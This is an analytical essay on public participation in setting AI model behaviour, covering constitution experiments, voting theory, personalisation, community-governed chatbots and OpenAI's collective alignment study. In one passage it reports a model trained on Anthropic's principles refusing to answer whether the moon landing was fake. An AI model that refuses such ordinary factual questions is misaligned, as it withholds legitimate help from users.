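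Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the principles Anthropic was then using for Claude. They kept everything else the same, down to the random seeds, so any differences between the models should come from the constitutions. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and tended to describe good behaviour rather than forbid bad behaviour.

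| | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as an Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, as an Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better response, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 22 points means raters pick one model about 53% of the time. The difference was only just statistically significant, and it isn't clear which model did better, because the score is labelled "harmlessness" in the paper's text and "harmfulness" in its table.

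The clearest difference was in social bias. The team used a test whose questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model may fall back on stereotypes. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. On the OpinionQA survey questions, it was two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give opinions. But it was more forthcoming about facts. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer.

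The experiment showed that a developer can train on principles from the public without making a model noticeably less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public got the behaviour it wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and participants voted on abstract principles without seeing how they would change the model's answers.

Participants largely agreed with one another. On the typical statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could therefore transcend partisan divides. That may be too hopeful, because some of the principles, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", were very hard to disagree with. People are more likely to disagree when two good principles conflict, for example when the most helpful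 answer is also somewhat dangerous. Participants weren't asked about such cases. All the principles counted equally, and the model had to make the trade-offs.

Our user was complaining about balanced answers, and she would have lost because one of the public's principles favours balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation.

### The vote inside ordinary training

One objection to writing the rules together is that there is no neutral way to add up people's values, so "what the public wants" depends on the method used. The same objection applies to companies that train on preference feedback, because they also add up people's values by a particular method.

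Halpern and colleagues describe how the standard method ranks answers in an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. It ranks them by Borda score, the probability that a random rater prefers an answer to a random alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. The score is named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, which critics have long complained rewards blandness.

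Scoring answers by their average win rate can also reward duplicates. Suppose there are two answers to a question about meat, one balanced and one that gives a verdict, and 60% of people prefer the balanced one. Now add a second verdict that is almost a copy of the first but that everyone finds slightly worse. The balanced answer beats each verdict 60% of the time, so it scores 0.6. The original verdict beats the balanced answer 40% of the time and its copy every time, so it scores 0.7 and wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about the original two answers. This is a realistic problem because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, though somebody still has to define "close".

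Real reward models also have to score answers that no rater has seen, which can cause a worse failure. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple type of reward model can give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers, which no standard voting rule would do.

A company that relies on this method is therefore already running an election, though it may never have thought of the method as a voting rule. An open process at least lets people see the rule and object to it.

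### Arrow, Sen and the missing perfect rule

Would some other rule avoid all such faults? Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, used two famous theorems to argue that none could. The first is Kenneth Arrow's. Suppose there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order. No method of combining their rankings into one consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions:

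- If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too.
- The combined ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Conitzer and colleagues reply that we should relax the second condition and let people's views of other options count. Many reasonable methods then become possible, but they can give different results. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank options A, B and C. For the question about meat, A might be a balanced answer, B a verdict and C an offer to argue from whichever perspective the user picks.

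| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

- The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C. Four of its voters move to A and two to B, so A wins by 12 to 11.
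- Ranked pairs looks at contests between two options at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the majority's preferences go round in a circle. The method drops the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, and B wins.

A company's announcement that "the public chose B" therefore means little unless the company explains how it counted the votes. For this reason, Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rules. But Arrow's theorem doesn't justify leaving the decision to the developer. Letting one person decide satisfies the first two conditions but violates the third, which requires that no single person dictate the result.

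The second theorem, by Amartya Sen, shows that no rule can always respect two people's right to decide their own private affairs while also following any preference that everyone shares. Mishra concludes that no single model can respect every user's private preferences, and that developers should align models with narrower groups. This is an argument for exit, but Sen's own example suggests that exit wouldn't solve the problem.

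Suppose a prude and his neighbour have one copy of a scandalous novel between them. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each controls only his own reading, the neighbour reads the book, although both would prefer that the prude did. This happens because each cares what the other reads. Our user cares what other people's chatbots tell them, so separate models wouldn't remove the problem.

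### An experiment with voting methods

Conitzer and colleagues chose near-ties for their example with 23 voters to make the methods disagree. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment that tried different methods on real people. They asked 114 American users of generative AI to consider how a model should interpret political videos. Participants saw GPT-4's account of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate and discussed it with a chatbot, then with each other. They voted on four options: keep the model as it was, have it give more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

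The team randomly assigned people to one of four voting systems. In each, participants divided tokens among the options. Under weighted voting, each token counted as one vote. Under quadratic voting, an option received the square root of the number of tokens a person put on it, so four tokens counted as two votes and each additional token added less. In half of the groups everyone had the same number of tokens, while in the other half a fifth of the people held 80% of them.

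Sharma and colleagues conclude that voting methods significantly influenced outcomes, but the average participant ranked the options in the same order in all four groups, giving the most tokens to specific facts, then emotions, then feedback, and the least to the current model. With quadratic voting, facts led emotions by 43% to 26% when people had equal tokens and by 33% to 31% when they had unequal tokens. Each group had only about 30 people, who differed widely from one another, so chance could explain much of this variation. The figures also describe how people divided their tokens before any square roots or differences in wealth were applied, so they can't show how far a rich minority would have swung the final count.

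The method had a clearer effect on what people thought of the process. Quadratic voting and equal tokens each made participants more confident that the vote wouldn't produce an unexpected outcome, and people with equal tokens saw more political equality in the system. These perceptions matter if a vote is meant partly to win consent. Some participants still doubted that anyone would act on the result.

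The discussions modestly support the idea that deliberation helps. People wrote longer arguments to each other than to the chatbot, and Sharma and colleagues report that the discussions helped them identify compromises, but neither finding measures whether anyone changed their mind. Who takes part may matter as much as how they talk. In separate interviews, ten journalists wanted more emotion and narrative in the model's account, while the public put more emphasis on clear facts and objectivity.

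### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

Even if every method has faults, a developer can decide which faults it most wants to avoid and test for them. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for doing this. They criticise Collective Constitutional AI for offering no formal guarantees and not using established results about voting.

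They suggest choosing a constitution the way voters elect a committee, with principles as the candidates. Some voting rules for committees give each group of voters seats in proportion to its size. If 40% of the public want models to take sides on moral questions, such a rule might give them a say over 38 of 95 principles, whereas group-aware consensus might give them none that the majority dislikes. The drawback is that principles, unlike committee members, can't negotiate with each other. If a constitution tells the model both to take sides and to stay neutral, the model has to resolve the contradiction.

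Bachmann and colleagues also propose testing the finished system. They describe it as a function that takes a user's question and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer, and produces a response. Developers could then measure whether the system meets conditions from voting theory. One condition is that nobody should do worse by taking part. To test it, a developer could run the system on many questions, with and without the preferences a vegan group submitted, and count how often the group would prefer the answer produced without its preferences. Another test compares the system's answer with the one it gives when it ignores all public input. If everyone prefers the second answer, the consultation has made things worse.

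Equal treatment alone would be a poor test, because a company could pass it by ignoring everyone. Bachmann and colleagues also want to check whether a system keeps passing over the same group, even if each decision looks defensible by itself.

The framework also covers stages that were not part of the 2023 experiment. The public could help decide whether a company should build a system at all, what kinds of text to train it on, and what standard it must meet before release. Voting on training data would give users some influence at the stage where they now have the least. Few people have views on individual documents, so Bachmann and colleagues would ask about the mix of sources. For technical choices such as a model's architecture, people could set limits on properties they care about, such as energy use, or rely on civil society groups with the necessary expertise.

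This is still a plan, and nobody has built the benchmarks it would need. Bachmann and colleagues leave open who counts as a stakeholder and how much weight each should have, though they exclude the developer because it ultimately decides what the system will be. The tests could reveal that a company had ignored the public, but they couldn't force it to act on the public's views.

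## Two other views: choice within common limits, and little power by either route

A user could have both exit and voice. She could choose the settings for her own conversations and vote on the rules that apply to everyone. A gloomier view is that companies control both routes, so users have little power either way.

### Who sets the limits

OpenAI favoured combining the two early on. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), it promised users more customisation and the public more input into its decisions about how the models behave. Combining them leaves open which decisions individuals should make for themselves and who sets that limit.

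Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, a paper led from Oxford, proposed three levels of control:

- The law comes first. Nobody should be able to personalise a model to incite genocide or produce child abuse material.
- Within the law, each developer sets its own limits. One might let users have a model with far-left or far-right values, while another allows only more centrist positions.
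- Users decide the rest, such as the reading level, the style and what the model remembers about them.

A lower level can't override a higher one. Most disputes about values fall in the middle level, where the developer decides based on its ethics, strategy or profits. The scheme is therefore close to what already happens. Kirk and colleagues sketch how various philosophers might limit personalisation, but don't choose between them. John Stuart Mill, for instance, might allow any personalisation that harms nobody else, while Michael Sandel might ask whether it serves the common good.

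Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, separates individual choice from common rules roughly as Mill does. Users should be free to personalise style, tone and length, because these mainly affect the person who chose them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm other people should be the same for everyone. Value-laden and emotionally charged topics fall in between. A model may personalise these only if the user can see and control what it is doing, and only with safeguards against reinforcing harmful patterns. Gârbacea wants open deliberation, a form of voice, to set the limits within which individuals choose, much as legal systems make rules for people who disagree about values.

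### Who bears the effects

Adapting a model to a user can change more than its tone, which seems the easiest thing to leave to individuals because hardly anyone else cares whether a user's chatbot is blunt or uses emoji. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine leading models on advice, moral judgment and debate. Personalisation generally made the models more emotionally validating and more deferential. Models giving advice became more willing to challenge a user's assumptions, while models acting as a social peer became less independent.

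Other people may then feel the effects. If a user asks about a quarrel with her sister, the sister has a stake in whether the chatbot simply takes the user's side. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had no information about them, another group's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's had a profile based on a questionnaire. Repeated use changed how close, competent and useful the AI seemed more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect people's attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information, and its two forms had different effects. Asking an AI for advice could also change how willing people said they were to ask other humans. Five days of conversations can't show whether anyone's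 friendships changed, but the results cast doubt on the idea that a chatbot's manner affects only its user.

Religious advice is harder to sort. A Catholic who asks how to keep Lent probably doesn't want a survey of world religions, and nobody is worse off if the chatbot answers from Catholic teaching. But a Jehovah's Witness might ask whether to accept a blood transfusion. If the patient is the user, the model can explain both the doctrine and the medical risk and leave the decision to her. If the patient is her young child, the child bears the risk, and the case for a common rule about what the model must say is much stronger. The topic and the faith are the same in both conversations, so a company can't sort requests by subject alone.

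The case for a common limit is clearest when a user wants a model's help to harm others, because the victim had no part in choosing the settings. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a user who adapts a model to write misogynistic comments for social media. Such a limit is hard to enforce because a company's rules don't bind someone who retrains an open-weight model at home, so the law has to deal with what that person does with the model.

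A school district picks one tutoring system for thousands of pupils, and a pupil who dislikes how it teaches can't cancel the subscription. The school could still let her adjust the reading level, but if she or her parents think the tutor gives away answers too readily, they have to persuade the school to change it.

The user who asked about meat would gain something from this arrangement. Her own chatbot could reason from animal welfare, and she would have a say in what chatbots tell everyone else by default. But she might reject the division between private and shared matters. If animals count morally, nobody's diet is a private matter, because animals bear most of the effects. Someone who thinks animals don't count will see diet as a personal choice. The principle that people should choose for themselves in matters that affect only them can't settle this dispute, because the two sides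 disagree about who is affected.

### The Community Models trials

The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped run the 2023 experiment with Anthropic, later tried letting separate communities write rules for their own models. This combines exit and voice because the members leave the default model together and then govern its replacement. In its early call for partners, the project argued that no model could be perfectly aligned for everyone and that the world needed many models serving different groups.

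The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes how it worked. Members of a community proposed principles and voted on them in Polis, and the project selected among them by group-aware consensus, as in the 2023 experiment. Instead of training a model on the result, though, the system applied the constitution each time someone asked a question:

1. It analysed the question against the community's principles.
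2. It drafted an answer.
3. It evaluated the draft against the principles.
4. It revised the draft and showed the result to the user.

A community can change its rules under this method without paying to retrain a model. But each answer takes more computation, and the rules can't give the model new knowledge, so a rule to respect Sri Lankan law works only as far as the model already knows that law.

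The project reported on three of the communities in detail.

Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a model that was fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English and could explain what AI policy would mean for different parts of Sri Lankan society. Their constitution emphasised knowledge of local government, data protection in line with Sri Lankan law, and local examples to explain technical ideas.

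A group of Nigerian digital influencers wanted help with the ethics of their work, particularly privacy, misinformation and cultural respect. Their model was supposed to warn them when they were near an ethical red line, respect the country's varied cultural and religious norms, and recommend local, community-driven solutions before outside help.

The third community was the Second Life Project, for people returning from long prison sentences. They wanted a safe place to ask questions, because therapists who work for parole departments can tell parole agents what they hear. Under their constitution, the model should understand trauma and how parole officers operate, and should always recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer.

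The group's entry in the project's *Community Model Library* explains what was wrong with the existing chatbots. Members had asked Claude and ChatGPT how someone coming out of a life sentence in San Francisco should reintegrate, and what someone on life parole should do after a drunk-driving charge. Both models gave boilerplate answers much like those of the parole department. Members also wanted to ask about pronouns and gender, where ideas had changed while they were in prison, without offending anyone. (Other entries in the library come from an interfaith group, a Moroccan business community and somebody who wanted a model to "make life a bit more surreal" in the spirit of David Lynch.)

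All three communities finished their constitutions and got working chatbots. But the people who had written the rules often didn't use the chatbots much afterwards. The project gives no usage figures, so it isn't clear how much use fell.

### Why the chatbots went unused

The Collective Intelligence Project thinks the personal chatbot it picked was the wrong kind of product for a collective constitution. People use a chatbot for their own tasks and can ask for a different answer if they dislike the first, so a constitution agreed with other people adds little. The project concludes that collective rules matter most in systems that no individual can control. Its examples are a school district's AI tutors, a state court's case-management tools and a hospital's triage system, where a patient can't move up the queue by prompting.

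Other research supports the first half of this explanation. In *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a study of people who customised AI companions and assistants, participants often described customising them as empowering. They liked having something unique, and 79% described better support, especially with practical tasks. People who can get these benefits on their own in a few minutes may see little reason to use a chatbot designed by a committee, even if they were on the committee.

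Several other explanations fit the trials just as well, though. The chatbots may simply have been worse products. The project acknowledges that a community's model sounds appealing until it feels less useful than ChatGPT, and that a tool like this needs a clear plan for reaching people. The constitutions may also have been too vague to make a noticeable difference, since people easily agreed that an AI should "be fair" but found it much harder to say what a fair answer would look like. And some of the needs were probably rare. Someone on parole may need to learn whom to call after an arrest only once, so the chatbot could be valuable even if she almost never opens it.

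Prompting probably won't get everyone what they need, either. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, said on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that people differ greatly in their skill at prompting, and expected a divide to emerge between the more and less skilled. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, describes a test of AI systems on practical questions about Sri Lanka's local elections. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt supplied the local context. If the journalists' chatbot had the same weakness, the members may have given up on it because it had too little information about Sri Lanka, regardless of who wrote its rules.

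A fairer test would give some members an ordinary chatbot and others the same chatbot with the community's constitution, and compare how much each group used it. The project recommends that future work include side-by-side demonstrations and start from specific questions that existing models get wrong. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, had such a starting point when it built a model to help revive the Māori language. According to *AI as commons*, it collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days and trained the model on its own hardware. That was a much bigger contribution than voting on principles, and its purpose was easy to understand.

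The project's conclusion about schools, hospitals and courts is plausible, but the trials support it only indirectly, because none of them involved such an institution. Cases like Rekognition provide a better argument for it, because a rule that people help to write is worth more to those who can't leave a system than to someone who can easily switch to another chatbot.

### Stanger's case that users have neither

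The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) writes in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that people who live with AI systems have "no exit and no voice". She rejects the assumptions, shared by everyone discussed so far, that users can leave a personal chatbot and that developers might listen to them.

Stanger argues that users who leave a chatbot lose the months of conversations and corrections that made it more useful, because they can't transfer them to a rival as they could a phone number. She thinks the right to take this history along is what separates a citizen from a subject. Running the AI on the user's own machine doesn't necessarily help. In May 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft announced a chip that lets a laptop run a model with 120 billion parameters, but the vendor is still in charge if it writes the software's permissions and can revise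 them.

On voice, Stanger points out that the same company trains the model, owns the computers it runs on and rewrites the rules whenever it likes. She expects self-regulation to fail because of what happened at Facebook. In 2020 the company set up an Oversight Board to review its content decisions, and eventually gave the board more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Stanger argues that when a company sets up the body meant to check it, the company also controls that body's remit and lifespan. She has the same worry about an AI standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026, which would be modelled on Wall Street's industry-funded regulator. The body would test models for dangerous abilities, but a model could pass every test and still leave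 its users unable to move their data or influence the rules.

Stanger proposes that civil society build an alternative, starting with public libraries. Each library would host a small AI system trained on its collections and local records. A board would set the system's rules, and the system would shut down after a fixed term unless the board renewed it. In her example, a woman tracing her grandmother's farm asks a historical society's AI about old deeds. The AI cites the box and folder for each answer, and when she spots a misdated photograph, her correction goes into the archive. Stanger estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years.

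Taken literally, "no exit and no voice" is too strong. Most of the active users in Awan and colleagues' survey had tried at least two chatbots in six months. Losing a conversation history makes switching harder but not impossible, and users can paste their written instructions into another chatbot. The point about laptops applies to software that the vendor controls, not to an open-weight model that someone runs with her own software.

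The library scheme could also have the same problem as the Community Models trials, where people approved of a locally governed AI but then used ChatGPT. The historical society's system has a better chance than most of being used, because it could answer questions from records that a general chatbot doesn't have. A library's AI that mainly helped people write emails would have a harder time.

A weaker version of Stanger's claim is more convincing. Users can leave and complain, but companies largely set the terms for both. With a legal right to take their history elsewhere, users would depend less on a company's goodwill when they leave.

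### What the feedback buttons collect

Ratings are the form of voice most readily available to users, and companies design how users can give them. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, examined ChatGPT's feedback features as of May 2023. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then write a comment and tick boxes based on whether the answer was helpful, honest and harmless. If they asked for a second answer, they could rate it as better than the first, worse or the same.

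These features made some kinds of feedback easy and others impossible. Users couldn't revise a rating later, discuss it with other users or submit one as a group. Only people who used ChatGPT could rate it, which excluded anyone who was affected by it but didn't use it.

Cooper and Zafiroglu also surveyed 526 users, and asked which features they had used:

| Type of feedback | Share of respondents |
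|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 76.0% |
| Comparison with a second answer | 62.9% |
| Written comment | 29.0% |

The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, improve the model for their own uses or report faults. Of the motives the survey listed, social or ethical concern was the least common. Only 11.2% had received any follow-up from OpenAI. By May 2024 the company had replaced the open text box that followed a thumbs-down with a set of categories.

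Rating buttons can improve a model when users and the company want the same thing. OpenAI used ChatGPT feedback about false answers, along with other data, to make GPT-4 less likely to invent facts than its predecessor. Users could also raise ethical concerns in the text box, but few did. Cooper and Zafiroglu think the design encouraged people to see themselves as helping to fix a product. They may be right, but they didn't compare it with another design, and users may run into wrong answers more often than unethical ones. Most of their respondents were under 35, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT, so the group may have been unusually interested in technical performance.

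This defence doesn't help users who share a complaint that the company doesn't want to hear. They can't find each other through the buttons, and only the company knows how many there are. They could meet on Reddit or in OpenAI's forum, but four-fifths of the respondents hadn't shared feedback anywhere else.

### Participation without legal force

An organised consultation removes many of these restrictions. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* that such a consultation still gives people no real power if the company is free to ignore them.

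Maas and Moreno Inglés start from a ladder of citizen participation that Sherry Arnstein, who wrote about urban planning, published in 1969. On the lowest rungs, the authorities educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. On the middle rungs, they consult people but needn't act on the answers. Citizens share or hold the power to decide only on the highest rungs. Maas and Moreno Inglés think that only these highest rungs amount to empowerment, and that people should be able to refuse a system altogether as well as suggest improvements.

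A voluntary consultation falls short of this even when the company adopts every suggestion, because the company could consult nobody next time. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare it to living under a benevolent dictator, who could stop treating his subjects well at any moment. Political philosophers call this domination, and they object to it even while the dictator is benevolent. By this standard, the 1,002 Americans who wrote a constitution in 2023 had no power over Anthropic, however faithfully the researchers used their votes.

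Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to provide "participation teeth". The European Union's AI Act mentions involving outside stakeholders, but the recitals they quote qualify this with "when relevant" or "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to companies. They suggest requiring an independent person or body to take part in the design process, recommend which stakeholders to include and check what the developer does with their input. Developers would have to publish the input and show how they had used it, and participants could contest the result. They also want to explore different forms of ownership, such as cooperatives, because a company that owns the data and the computers will keep most of the power whatever the consultation rules are.

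Maas and Moreno Inglés respond to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argued in 2022 against calls to democratise AI by increasing participation. He argued that participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a strong justification, such as the need to legitimise coercion. He thought AI didn't create new forms of coercion, because it coerces people only where institutions such as courts already do. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI is now so embedded in medicine, finance and justice that nobody can opt out of it. This is a good reply for a hospital's triage system, but it does less to justify a public vote on the manners of a personal chatbot, which people can more easily refuse to use.

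The best reply to Maas and Moreno Inglés is that people can have influence without the power to compel anyone. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave and changed its Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Publishing what the public asked for also makes it easier for critics to embarrass a company that does something else. And a legal duty to consult might achieve very little if a company could meet it just by listening and writing a report.

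One of Stanger's examples suggests that it matters a great deal whom the public is advising. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry invited 447 people, recruited through a text-message lottery, to discuss what platforms should do about deepfake scam advertisements. Many at first favoured mandatory transparency about algorithms, but support fell by 27.5 percentage points after they weighed the trade-offs. Nearly nine in ten backed requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months the government wrote their concerns into anti-fraud legislation. The participants couldn't compel anyone either, but they were advising a government that could bind the platforms and that voters could remove.

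## Do developers adopt what the public tells them?

An AI company that consults the public doesn't answer to voters, so participants depend on its staff to act on what they said. OpenAI's collective alignment study of August 2025 is a good test of whether staff do so, because the company published the participants' responses and explained some of its refusals. OpenAI revised the Model Spec sixteen days after announcing the results. But the change most clearly linked to the study clarified an existing rule, and the company turned down or postponed two requests for things its models didn't yet offer.

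A participant's view had to pass through several hands before it could affect ChatGPT:

| Step | Who is in charge | How a view can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts and answers | OpenAI's researchers | The subject never comes up |
| Ranking the answers | Participants | Too few others share the view |
| Comparing rankings with the Spec | An OpenAI model | The model finds no disagreement |
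| Drafting a change | A researcher or a model | The draft misses the point |
| Reviewing the draft | OpenAI's staff | It conflicts with policy or product plans |
| Training | OpenAI's staff | The model doesn't learn the new behaviour |

### What participants saw

The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different answers. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained the ranking, scored some ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote criteria of their own. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't ask participants to read the Model Spec.

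*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, gives examples of the prompts. One user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Another, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead, asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Cases like these are harder than the abstract principles in Anthropic's 2023 experiment.

OpenAI still chose the topics. The prompts covered twelve principles from the February 2025 Model Spec that the researchers considered open to disagreement. Someone who thought the Spec omitted an important subject could mention it only in comments on a prompt about something else.

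To find out where the public and the Spec disagreed, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by how well they followed the Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

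### What the 80% figure shows

Four answers can be compared in six pairs. If the 80% is the share of pairs ranked the same way, as in the follow-up's own measures, the ranker agreed with a typical participant on nearly five of the six, while a random ranking would agree on three on average. That is good evidence that the ranker's choices weren't wildly out of line with what these participants wanted.

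The ranker's agreement with participants is weaker evidence about the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the text. Under the Spec, for example, the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which people could apply in many ways. Where the wording is ambiguous, the ranker may rely on what it learned about which answers people like. It would then agree with participants even if the Spec gave it no guidance.

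Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec could separate the Spec's effect from that of the model's earlier training. If agreement fell to 55%, the Spec would account for most of the original agreement. If it fell only to 75%, the earlier training would.

The average could also hide a dissatisfied minority. An 80% average could mean that everyone agrees with the ranker 80% of the time, or that 60% of people agree 90% of the time and the other 40% agree only 65% of the time.

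People can agree with the Spec about which of four answers is best without getting everything they want from any of them. Hitzig and colleagues turned the participants' roughly 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts into checklists. For most prompts, the checklist had four criteria that were popular and compatible with each other. Models in the GPT-5 family generally met about two of the four. A perfect score wouldn't necessarily be desirable, since the checklists include the quirks of a fairly small group, but the result usefully qualifies the 80% figure.

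The checklists also show that a company can use written reasons, which earlier researchers had found hard to incorporate into training. In a validation study with new answers, individuals preferred the answer with the higher checklist score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, on about three-quarters of pairs.

Distilling the criteria into a short checklist made this worse for people with unusual views. One criterion for the basic-income prompt asked for a clear, one-sided stance instead of a balanced summary. Participants rated it negatively on average, and the checklist asks for thorough pros and cons. Our user who wants a verdict on meat probably wouldn't have gotten their way here either.

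### Turning rankings into rules

OpenAI focused on participants' widely shared preferences and tried two ways of drafting changes from them. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them.

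The researcher noticed things the automated version missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read everything if the next consultation has a million participants. OpenAI worries that heavy automation could make the process somewhat less legitimate, because people would find it harder to understand how their answers became a rule.

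Both versions involved inferring a general rule from particular cases. Suppose a participant prefers a rousing political speech to a refusal. She may think chatbots should write any political message, or she may just have found that refusal preachy. The obvious way to find out is to show her the proposed rule, which OpenAI didn't do. It had the chance when 685 of the original participants returned for Hitzig and colleagues' validation study, but there they only ranked more answers.

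Participants also judged each case without weighing what else a rule might affect. For example, OpenAI says they assessed erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. Participants had no vote in OpenAI's internal review. The reviewers did consider such effects, along with safety policy, changes already under way, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. They were less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority.

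### What OpenAI accepted and refused

The accepted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) quotes the rule before and after the change. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. Both versions forbid manipulating a person or group by exploiting their characteristics.

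OpenAI refused or postponed two others:

- **Tailored political content.** Many participants wanted the model to write more of it. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- **Erotica for consenting adults.** A large share of participants supported this, and it was consistent with what OpenAI had said it intended. The company postponed it until it had done more research and product work on safeguards.

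Under the revised rule, our user could get a speech in favour of a candidate who wants to ban factory farming, but not a letter that uses her neighbour's insecurities to win his vote.

The refusal to tailor political messages is easy to defend. Someone ranking answers to one prompt has no particular reason to think of a campaign sending a million different letters. The OpenAI Spec of October 2025 gives the example of a 41-year-old father who asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him information and general arguments but not tailor its persuasion to his circumstances, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

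But participants never heard that argument. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out that people may not fully evaluate safety in a brief ranking exercise. That is a reason to overrule them, but it is also a reason to give them more time and information. In the Taiwanese consultation on scam advertisements, support for mandatory algorithmic transparency fell sharply after people discussed the trade-offs. Support for tailored political content might have fallen too, and if it hadn't, OpenAI's refusal would have been harder to justify.

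OpenAI distinguished between clarifications, where participants wanted something the Spec's principles already supported, and changes of principle. The political wording looks like a clarification. So the public may have helped most by showing OpenAI where it had expressed itself badly, and had least influence where the two disagreed. Three decisions are too few to establish a pattern, and the erotica decision doesn't fit this one neatly, since OpenAI postponed something it said it favoured.

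### From the Spec to the models

OpenAI kept its promise to change the text. In its release note of 12 September 2025, OpenAI credited the collective alignment process with several improvements. The version of 27 October contains the new wording on broad audiences, but still rules out tailored political persuasion and restricts erotica to particular contexts.

There is less evidence of public influence in later revisions. OpenAI's notes from October and December 2025 and August 2026 describe changes on mental health, emotional reliance, teenagers and false premises, but none credits another public consultation.

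On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as a way to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, says OpenAI also adjusted some defaults and retired most of the detailed style guidance, and it doesn't mention a consultation either.

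In Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI describes much the same hierarchy as before. OpenAI writes the Spec, and developers and then users direct the model within the Spec's limits. Users have a say over their own conversations but no formal part in writing the rules.

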